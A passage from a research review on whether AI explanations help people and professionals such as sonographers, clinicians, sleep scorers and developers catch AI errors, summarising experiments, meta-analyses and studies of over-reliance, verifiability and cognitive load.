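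In an experiment with 61 non-experts, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model. Afterwards, the PatchLens group correctly answered an average of 7.44 out of 13 questions about language models, and the Transformer Explainer group answered 8.66. The difference of 1.22 has a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so it's unclear which tool taught more.

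PatchLens users found the work less mentally demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10, compared with 8 for the other group (p = .009). They also explored more. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one person in the other group. But they were more likely to overestimate what they had learned, rating their own understanding above their test results on six of nine topics, compared with one topic for the other group. PatchLens's usability score was 59.1, below the benchmark of 68.

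Lincroft and colleagues did not measure trust in a model's answers, but they asked about trust in the logit lens during an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students. Some of the students said their trust came from talking to the people running the workshop, not from anything the technique had shown them, and most users of a commercial chatbot would have no such people to talk to.

None of these studies tested whether seeing activations helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The closest evidence comes from lessons about how language models work, and it is mixed. Lincroft and colleagues cite two studies. In an experiment by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson on how a model works and its limitations did not stop people from adopting wrong recommendations, and it led them to ignore right ones more often. In a study by Clerc and colleagues, students judged a model's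 responses more accurately after a two-hour workshop.

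## Why do explanations help people catch errors in some tasks and not in others?

Across many experiments, adding an explanation to an AI's answer hardly changes how often people decide correctly. In a few tasks it has helped a great deal, and researchers disagree about what those tasks have in common.

### The record so far

In early experiments, people usually made better decisions with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have improved their results. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were real or fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

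For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score did better than people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy further. With beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

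Meta-analyses show the same pattern. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles and found that people who saw explanations did 0.07 standard deviations better than people who saw only the AI's answer, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles and found a gain of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If test scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is less than one extra right answer in 100. Even this may be an overestimate, because the gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant when Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias.

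Haag found no significant difference between attributions, similar examples, and descriptions of changes that would reverse the AI's answer. The analysis covered only these types of explanation, so its results may not apply to reasoning written by language models.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared people working with AI against whichever of the two was better alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone mattered much more. The combination beat both when the people were more accurate, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with help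 from an AI that scored 73%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with help from an AI that also scored 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

These averages may be low partly because participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies deliberately varied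 feedback, so another difference between them could explain the result. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their participants used the AI well, but explanations still added no benefit beyond showing the AI's confidence score.

### Puzzles and logic questions

The averages combine tasks in which explanations may have opposite effects. Cohen and colleagues found such a contrast in three experiments with university science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer.

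In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of patterns with one panel missing, and students chose the missing panel from eight options. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61), but the explanation raised it to 3.81 without making their answers more accurate.

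The other two experiments compared separate groups of 20 students, with each group working on ten problems. One experiment gave 100 students the same kind of puzzle and included a group without AI. The other gave 80 students law school logic questions. In every group that saw the AI's answers, six of the ten were correct.

| Task and display | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
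|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On puzzles, students who read explanations corrected fewer than half as many mistakes as those who saw probabilities. On logic questions, however, explanations from a language model worked better on every measure and raised accuracy well above the 60% that students would have scored by copying the AI.

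The puzzle result is the weaker of the two. Each group made only 80 decisions about wrong answers, and the difference between 16.2% and 37.5% narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The two displays also came from different models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on puzzles of this kind, produced the probabilities. The researchers chose ten puzzles for each group so that its model would get six right, which means the groups faced different AI mistakes, and some may have been harder to correct.

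The logic experiment also has a problem, because the paper reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for differences in accuracy and in error recovery. Two different outcomes would almost never produce the same statistic, so at least one of the two figures is probably a copying error. This may not matter much because the gap in accuracy is large, but other researchers should repeat the experiment before designers rely on it.

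In an earlier version of their paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen and colleagues argued that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. In the revised version, they drop that title and conclude, more cautiously, that the best display depends on the task. That conclusion also fits the trust ratings better. In both of the larger experiments, the display that produced the highest accuracy also received the highest average trust rating: probabilities for puzzles, and the language model's explanations for logic.

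### When checking is cheaper than solving

The leading account of such differences is that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

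The help is one-sided, because a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. But the user now needs to solve only the mazes where the drawn route fails. Fok and Weld calculate how far this could go with a hypothetical AI that is right only 10% of the time. If people could recognise every right answer and solved the remaining cases themselves, then:

team accuracy = AI accuracy + (AI error rate × person's own accuracy)

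Someone who is right 80% of the time when working alone would reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, so even a very poor AI would help a little if people could check its answers. But spotting a mistake doesn't supply the right answer, so correcting it still depends on the user's own skill.

Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that an AI has wrongly classified as positive. Highlighting a sentence praising the special effects shows what influenced the AI, but the reader must still read to the end to discover that the reviewer hated the film. If someone asks where Einstein was born, however, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify the AI's answer. The same type of explanation can therefore let people check the answer in one task but not in another, which could be why Haag found that the type of explanation made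 no significant difference.

On this account, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for a single decision. The encyclopedia sentence would be just as useful if the model had found it after reaching its answer some other way. A faithful list of a large model's weights would be useless to most people. If Fok and Weld are right, designers who want people to catch errors should show evidence about the answer, which may have little to do with the model's internals.

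Fok and Weld's survey of earlier research supports the idea. It lists 29 combinations of study and task, and in five of them the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, confidence scores without explanations had the same effect. However, Fok and Weld could already see the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. A fairer test would have people rate the explanations before anyone knew whether they had worked.

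Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of engaging with the task against what they would gain from it, and that an explanation changes this decision only if it reduces the effort. Five experiments with 731 people supported this account, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier.

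In its simplest form, the idea is that checking pays when:

chance of an AI error × value of catching it > cost of checking

Suppose a loan tool misreads the documents in 10% of applications, and each mistake that slips through takes the officer 30 minutes to deal with later. A check that always catches the mistake would save an average of 0.10 × 30 = 3 minutes of later work. If checking means rereading the whole file for ten minutes, the officer saves time on average by skipping it. A paragraph about the applicant's finances wouldn't shorten the check, but a link to the line on the payslip where the tool found the income might cut it to two minutes, which would make checking worthwhile. If the tool improved and misread only 2% of applications, the check would save an average of just 36 seconds of later work, and a busy officer would again have reason to skip it. This calculation counts only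 the officer's time, and the applicant would probably value the check much more highly.

Some answers can't be checked, no matter how much effort someone puts in. Fok and Weld point out that two people may submit identical loan applications and only one of them may default. An explanation can help a loan officer verify an applicant's income, but not the AI's prediction about whether the applicant will default.

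Heatmaps have a mixed record, perhaps for the same reason. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), domain experts doing a real manufacturing task had a median error rate five times lower when the AI's answers came with heatmaps. When a heatmap marks a spot on a product, an inspector can probably look there and see whether there is a fault. Many of the people gathering mushrooms couldn't do the same, because they didn't know which features to look for.

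### Does this account fit the puzzles and logic questions?

It fits the written explanations for the puzzles well. A sentence about shapes changing from one panel to the next is hard to check without going through the grid panel by panel, which is much of the work of solving the puzzle. The researchers also had the model explain only the answer it chose, so when the AI was wrong, students read an argument for the wrong panel and nothing about the other seven.

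For the logic questions, the researchers had the model explain all four options in a sentence or two each, and they showed students the unedited text. Students could then compare the options instead of judging one argument on its own, much like readers who see arguments for and against an answer. Fok and Weld had predicted that being able to compare options would matter. They imagined a maze in which someone has to find the nearest of three exits. They argued that showing the route to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, but showing the shortest route to each exit would.

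The logic result also challenges Fok and Weld's view that written arguments about logic questions are impossible to verify. They based this view on an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations covered only one or two of the options. People may need explanations for all of them. This is consistent with the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 559 people gained nothing from reading an AI's reasoning about similar questions. But that experiment also used different models and much longer texts, and nobody has yet varied only the number of options explained.

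Cohen and colleagues also suggest that explanations in words may suit verbal problems but be awkward for visual ones. Haag argues more generally that an explanation works when its form fits the demands of the task. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why explanations in words didn't help the 559 people with a verbal problem. It is also hard to test unless researchers can say in advance which forms fit which tasks.

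The idea that explanations help by letting people check answers fits the probabilities least well, because a percentage doesn't let anyone verify an answer. Yet students who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes on the puzzles, while students without any AI solved only 24.6% of their puzzles. The likely reason is that the display gave a probability for each of the eight panels, so students could see when the AI's first choice was doubtful and pick the runner-up. On the logic questions, the model often gave a wrong answer a very high probability, so students had little reason to consider the alternatives.

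Explanations may also help people recognise which cases they are likely to get wrong themselves, and this doesn't require them to catch the AI's errors. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had first learned about the AI's general logic became better judges of their own ability, and so delegated more often and more effectively.

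### Making people think first

Even an easy check helps only if people do it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two groups. One uses explanations or confidence scores to try to help users understand the AI and how reliable it is. The other gets users to consider the evidence for themselves.

The second family includes cognitive forcing, designing the interface so that people have to think before accepting an answer. The tool might prompt users for their own decision before showing its recommendation, or make them wait for it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists both among the ways to reduce over-reliance, and notes that explanations alone have not reduced it and can make it worse.

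Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The version of a tool that protects users best may therefore score lowest on a questionnaire. Fok and Weld add that forcing takes time and effort, and suggest that explanations people can verify would make it less of a burden.

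Forcing people to answer first makes them do much of the work before they know whether they need to, and it doesn't make the AI's answer easier to check. It should therefore help most when people are able to solve the problem themselves. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, answering first gave students only limited protection. All of them chose an answer before they saw the AI's, but when the two conflicted, the least confident students still switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. When the AI was wrong, students ended up with the correct answer only about a third of the time, both before and after they saw the explanation.

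A bank could limit the burden by asking officers to decide first only when the tool is unsure. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate a similar policy would have been on the puzzles. The policy accepted the AI's answer when the AI's first choice was more than ten percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise used the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% the same students achieved when they made every decision. This is only a calculation from existing answers, which the students gave after seeing the AI's probabilities. Bansal and colleagues tested a milder version with participants, in which the AI gave reasons for an alternative answer only when its confidence was low. People followed the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

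### What people check in real conversations

Experiments give people a reason to check, such as a bonus for each correct answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined what chatbot users did without such an incentive, in 489,283 exchanges that people had shared or agreed to release. Most of the conversations were with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity, and none took place after 2025.

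In about three-quarters of the exchanges, the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The user questioned or disputed it in 28.7% of these cases and otherwise carried on. Questioning included asking "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", while disputing meant saying the answer was wrong or offering a different one.

The answers gave users little to check. In 31.9% of them, the chatbot referred to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Some users may have seen links that the saved records didn't preserve, so the gap could be smaller. Still, a phrase such as "according to official guidance" can make an answer sound checked while leaving the user to find the guidance, the part of checking that takes the most effort.

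Expressions of uncertainty were associated with slightly more questioning relative to disputing, especially when people wanted technical help. Among people looking for information, those who received a visible reasoning trace were more likely to dispute the answer than to ask for support. The traces may have exposed mistakes, or people who use reasoning models may ask harder questions. Biswas and Lin can't separate these possibilities because they observed the conversations without controlling what users saw.

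The 28.7% is also an uncertain measure of how much people check. A language model sorted the replies, and one human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it had labelled as questioning or disputing. Nobody measured how many such replies it missed. The records also don't include clicks on links or searches in another window, so a user who checked an answer elsewhere and found it correct would count as having accepted it. The checks that do appear are often the easiest ones, such as asking the chatbot whether it is sure. That takes a few seconds, but the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

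## Do explanations help professionals, or mainly add to their work?

Doctors and nurses can check an AI's answer in ways that most chatbot users can't, such as examining the patient, repeating a measurement or noticing that a recommendation makes no medical sense. But most of them know no more about machine learning than other non-specialists. They can tell whether the model's stated reasons are medically sound, but not whether those reasons produced the answer. They are also short of time, and an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read would add 20 minutes to a shift with 60 alerts.

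Explanations can also take up attention. Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands, and psychologists call the part spent on understanding the display, instead of the problem, extraneous load. A sonographer puzzling over the colours of a heatmap has less attention left for the ultrasound image.

Researchers often measure load with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that asks people to rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers can also record where people look or how long they take. Time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because someone may take longer over a confusing explanation or over a useful one that prompts a careful check. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) observe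 that most evaluations of explainable AI concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. Much of the evidence about professionals' load therefore comes from timings, eye movements and complaints.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

Sonographers usually estimate a fetus's age by measuring part of its body, such as head circumference, and comparing the result with a growth chart. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate age by eye from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads.

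They did this in three stages, at least a day apart. In the first, they saw only the images. In the second, they also saw a model's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks. In the third, they saw the estimate and an explanation, which matched parts of the new image with similar parts of the model's training images.

| | Image only | With the model's estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
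|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Time per image | – | 17.2 seconds | 19.6 seconds |

Seeing the model's estimate cut the clinicians' average error by a third. Adding an explanation had no significant further effect on error, and no significant effect on trust, time or agreement with the model. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly, but that may only reflect practice, since they were doing the task for the third time.

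Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance by how far the clinicians moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the model estimates 24 and the sonographer settles on 23, the weight given to the model's estimate is (20 − 23) / (20 − 24) = 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 when sonographers saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw the explanation, again not a significant difference.

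The effect of the explanation varied widely between clinicians, which the averages don't show. Six became more accurate with it and four less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. The average change across all ten was an improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% margin of about three days either way, so the explanations could have been a real help to the group or a slight hindrance.

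The clinicians' comments were just as varied. One said that seeing which parts of the image the model focused on improved "trust and understanding". Another found the explanations "very confusing" because the highlighted areas often seemed unrelated to the image. A third lost interest in the algorithm's predictions and stopped revealing them, and this clinician's error rose by 4.4 days.

The clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved (a correlation of 0.74), which suggests that clinicians can tell whether an explanation is useful to them. But Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of prescribing in which clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with its influence on their decisions. In their own study, nothing they knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, though with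 only ten people they could have detected only a very strong predictor.

In this task, the clinicians would have done better by copying the model, whose average error was only 9.4 days. When they misjudged whether to rely on the model, they more often ignored a better estimate than followed a worse one. The explanations did not significantly change this. The experience may even have put some clinicians off such tools, because their comfort with using one in practice fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5 over the whole study (p = 0.046).

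Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the explanations did not match how clinicians think. Sonographers are used to measurements and anatomical landmarks, and none of them had used heatmaps to analyse images before. Interpreting the unfamiliar display may have added to their cognitive load, which the researchers did not measure. Longer use or better training might reduce the problem.

The kind of explanation probably matters too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment on X-rays by Prinster and colleagues. Radiologists who saw which features of the image had influenced the AI became more accurate, and more receptive to its advice, than those who saw comparisons with typical examples. The type of explanation affected how much they trusted and relied on the AI, largely without their noticing.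 Comparisons with examples puzzled many of the sonographers. Similar photographs had helped people identify mushrooms, but the sonographers had to compare small patches of grainy scans.

### Trust in explained advice, right or wrong

Earlier studies of clinicians' trust had mixed results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. Clear, relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones could lower it.

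This count makes the case for explanations look stronger than it is. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and the five positive ones relied on what clinicians said in surveys or interviews. In the largest, which surveyed 295 doctors in Taiwan, those who found an AI's results easier to understand were more inclined to trust it. But doctors who already liked the idea of medical AI may have given high ratings for both ease of understanding and trust.

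In another of the studies, Gaube and colleagues showed 223 doctors X-rays, some with marks that explained the AI's advice. The marks had little or no effect on trust. They significantly improved diagnostic accuracy among doctors who weren't radiologists (p = 0.042), but not among radiologists (p = 0.12). These results fit the idea that explanations mostly help people who know less about the task, but they don't prove that the two groups differed.

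More trust is harmful when the advice is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations of incorrect recommendations led clinicians to choose worse antidepressant treatments. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study by Naiseh and colleagues in which 41 doctors and pharmacists considered an AI's advice about chemotherapy. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the advice but did not help them recognize when it was wrong.

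Clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, also accepted a great deal of apparently wrong advice. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten specialists each reviewed ten real COVID-19 cases, with predictions of whether the patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. Each case had three explanations: SHAP bars, a decision tree, and a diagram of how a simpler model had connected the patient's details. The specialists knew that some predictions were wrong, but they didn't know that half were.

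The specialists agreed with 86% of the AI's predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 incorrect ones, or 72%. The two specialists who had described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with 90% of the predictions they saw.

Nobody judged the cases without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the clinicians' agreement with the AI. The "correct" answers were just the decisions the hospital's doctors had made during the pandemic, and many of the misclassified cases seem to have been borderline, so agreeing with the AI may have been reasonable in some of them. Specialists with more years of experience also tended to agree with the AI more, so expertise in the subject didn't make these clinicians more willing to overrule it.

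### Higher trust among sleep scorers

The largest rise in professionals' reported trust comes from a study of sleep recordings. Kraft and colleagues worked with eight professional scorers, who mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in a patient's brain waves. In some sessions the scorers saw only an AI's suggestions of where each arousal might begin. In others they also saw the AI's confidence at each moment, its threshold for reporting an arousal, and attributions showing which signals had influenced it.

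On a scale from 1 to 10, the scorers rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them. They had rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, so with explanations they trusted the AI slightly more than themselves. All eight said they fully understood the explanations and that the explanations helped them check the AI's suggestions. Seven were willing to use the system as it was or with small changes.

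The scorers' accuracy is harder to interpret. Each scorer used the AI in two ways, either from the start or as a second check after scoring the recording by hand. Kraft and colleagues compared the results with the original clinic's markings using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a scorer finds most of the arousals and marks few false ones.

| | AI alone (F1) | Scorer with AI (F1) | Median time |
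|---|---|---|---|
| AI from the start, suggestions only | 0.74 | 0.58 | 18 minutes |
| AI from the start, with explanations | 0.64 | 0.54 | 36 minutes |
| AI as a second check, suggestions only | 0.75 | 0.52 | 38 minutes |
| AI as a second check, with explanations | 0.66 | 0.59 | 66 minutes |

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when the AI served as a second check. They got this figure by dividing the scorers' F1 by the AI's own, which gives 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without. They needed some adjustment because each session used a different patient's recording, and the AI did better on some than on others. But the scorers' own F1 rose only from 0.52 without explanations to 0.59 with them, and when scorers had the AI from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations than without. Much of the reported improvement comes from the AI's weaker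 performance on the recordings that came with explanations. A fairer test would use the same recording for all scorers, giving some the explanations and others only the suggestions.

It is also unclear what counts as a correct answer. The AI had been trained on the clinic's markings, so a scorer who followed it would tend to agree more with those markings. The researchers therefore built a second standard from the markings on which several scorers agreed. By that standard, the AI's help did not change the average F1, which was 0.57 before and after the second check. The scorers found more of the arousals but also accepted more false ones.

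One scorer clearly trusted the AI too much. This person said it had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but only 35% of its suggestions were right by the scorers' shared standard, and 62% by the clinic's. After checking two recordings with the AI, the scorer had found 75 of the 76 agreed arousals, up from 56, but the number of false ones had also risen, from 156 to 236.

The explanations can't be the only cause of this. In a session without them, the same scorer checked only the places the AI had suggested, skipped the rest of the recording and finished in five minutes. By the clinic's standard, this scorer's total count in that session was the most accurate of the eight. The shortcut worked because the AI performed well on that recording, but that result could encourage someone to take the same shortcut on a recording where the AI does badly.

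These scorers may also have been unusually open to AI. Many of the experts the researchers approached refused to take part, mainly because they feared AI would replace them or didn't want to give away their expertise.

### What explanations cost in time and attention

Sleep scoring took about twice as long with explanations, as the table shows. They added 18 minutes when the scorers had the AI from the start and 28 minutes when they used it as a second check. Each session covered only about three hours of one patient's sleep, so the extra time would add up in a laboratory with many patients.

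Explanations probably add less time in everyday use than they did in the study. The study required scorers to engage with the explanations, and they sped up after the first few. Some took about as long with explanations as without. One said explanations made the work "much faster", but the recorded times only partly support this. That scorer was 1.5 times faster with explanations when using the AI from the start, but about half as fast when using it as a second check.

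Explanations also differ in how long they take to read. Bergomi and colleagues timed two of their specialists as a rough measure of cognitive load. Both averaged 17 seconds on the SHAP bars, between 20 and 30 on the diagram of the simpler model, and more than 30 on the decision tree. The specialists were thinking aloud, which would have slowed them down.

The quickest format to read was also the most popular, but Bergomi and colleagues suggest that simple bars may encourage people to rely on the AI too much, while a decision tree makes them reason more. Their study can't show whether this happened, because the specialists said whether they agreed with the AI only after seeing all three explanations.

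The sonographers took 2.4 seconds longer per image when they had an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't show that explanations take no time to use, because the average may combine sonographers who studied them with others who ignored them. The doctors and pharmacists whom Naiseh and colleagues interviewed about prescribing cancer drugs often skipped explanations because they seemed redundant or complicated, or delayed the decision. Several said they would be reluctant to use the tool at all because some explanations took so much effort to understand.

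Eye tracking can help distinguish whether explanations help professionals or mainly add to their work. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool on 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses at a German hospital. The tool suggested six changes to a month's shifts, such as giving a nurse a day off when it expected too many staff. In one version, each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

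Most participants who engaged with the reasons found them useful, and five said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. Three complained of too much information, and a few never noticed the reasons. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions was almost the same with or without reasons. Their scores on a trust questionnaire did not change significantly, although several said in interviews that the reasons had increased their trust.

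The reasons did change where people looked. The advice panel's share of their viewing time rose from a median of 18.8% to 23.7%, while the shift plan's share fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The average total viewing time for the main parts of the screen stayed at about 160 seconds, so participants seem to have made time for the reasons by looking less at the plan.

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people took the presence of a reason as reassurance instead of checking for themselves. That is plausible, since a manager who reads "reduction of overstaffing" knows what to look for but still has to check the plan to see whether it is true. However, the study didn't establish which suggestions were good. People may also have needed less time with the plan if the reasons helped them find the relevant shift sooner.

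The same participants had more trouble with displays of uncertainty. The tool forecast how many staff the ward would need and how many would be absent, and one version drew a shaded band around each forecast, which was wider when the forecast was less certain. Many participants looked for the band's highest point instead of its widest, even with a note explaining how to read it, and one asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when they saw the bands. They could still tell which days needed a change of plan, and the bands didn't make them noticeably better or worse at it.

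### Explanations that make the next step easier

An explanation can reduce a professional's work if it answers that kind of question. Software developers often scan code for security flaws with programs that can produce hundreds of warnings but give little indication of what is wrong. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) built an add-on called SAFE that uses a language model to explain each warning (*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*).

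In the first version, the model was given the warning and a short piece of the code. In the second, it had to look up the rule behind the warning and read the relevant parts of the project before answering. The second version also put a short summary first, made the details optional, and linked each step of the explanation to the line of code it described.

Twenty-four people tried both versions, deciding whether each warning was real and suggesting how to fix the code. Ten were software developers and only one was a security engineer. Fourteen had never used this kind of scanning program.

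| | First version | Second version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0 to 100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |
| Real flaws for which people suggested a correct fix | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Warnings judged correctly | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Time per warning | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 0.21 |

Participants also rated how clear the next steps were, and the second version scored 0.67 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale. This was the largest gain among the five ratings of the explanations, although it narrowly missed significance after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.057). The higher share of correct fixes is also consistent with clearer next steps. Trust in the tool's assessment rose by only 0.04 points.

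The interviews suggest why trust stayed flat. The links to the code helped participants find and understand a problem, but participants based their trust in the tool on their own reading of the code. Two said that the notes in the code made the work easier without making the tool's verdict more believable. This seems a sensible way to use an explanation, because a developer who checks the code has less need to rely on the tool's verdict. A questionnaire about trust could therefore miss most of the benefit.

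The experiment can't show which change helped, because the two versions differed in both content and layout. Both versions also gave explanations, so it can't show the effect of adding them to a tool that has none. An earlier study by the same group came closer to testing that. Twenty people judged warnings with a prototype of SAFE and with an ordinary scanning program that gave only its standard messages. They rated the prototype's explanations higher, at 4.24 out of 6 compared with 3.45, but were no better at telling real flaws from false alarms when using it.

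Explaining each warning well may also fail to reduce the larger burden, which is the number of warnings. At a workshop on the first version, the most experienced of those surveyed said that developers often lack the motivation to start on a thousand warnings. A tool that listed the most serious warnings first might save more effort than one that explained each warning better.

### Why professionals still ask for explanations

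Many professionals want explanations despite these mixed results. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. The participants saw the main factors behind each prediction, such as heart rate or blood pressure.

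Participants wanted explanations most for complex patients and difficult decisions. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when a tool assigns a bed than when it distinguishes pneumonia from another lung disease. Seven participants said that a good explanation could direct their attention when they had too much information, or prompt them to make a safety check. An explanation can therefore reduce cognitive load if it saves a clinician from searching the whole record.

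Training is another reason to provide explanations. A senior nurse said that junior staff need them more because they are still learning, and two participants in the nurse-scheduling study thought the tool's extra information would be most useful to beginners. But beginners are also less able to recognise a bad explanation, so a junior nurse who learns from a tool's explanations could also learn its mistakes. One of the sleep scorers warned that having AI from the start was "somewhat tempting for newcomers".

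Explanations can also help when a clinician and the tool disagree. A senior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that a plausible explanation would be a reason to think again. One of the sleep scorers used explanations similarly, checking why the AI had marked something before deciding "who was right". A professional who disagrees with an unexplained result can only defer to the tool or overrule it, but an explanation may point to something they missed or show that the tool lacks important information about the patient.

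The participants weren't very concerned when two methods produced different explanations for the same alert. A clinician can check a patient's falling blood pressure whether or not it influenced the prediction. Some participants also said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same clinical decision. Six trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation, and one nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

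However, Rahman and colleagues showed the clinicians only correct predictions. A poor explanation does little harm when the alert is right and the clinician examines the patient anyway. It matters more when the alert is wrong and the explanation is convincing enough to stop the clinician from questioning it. These interviews can't show how clinicians would respond in that situation.

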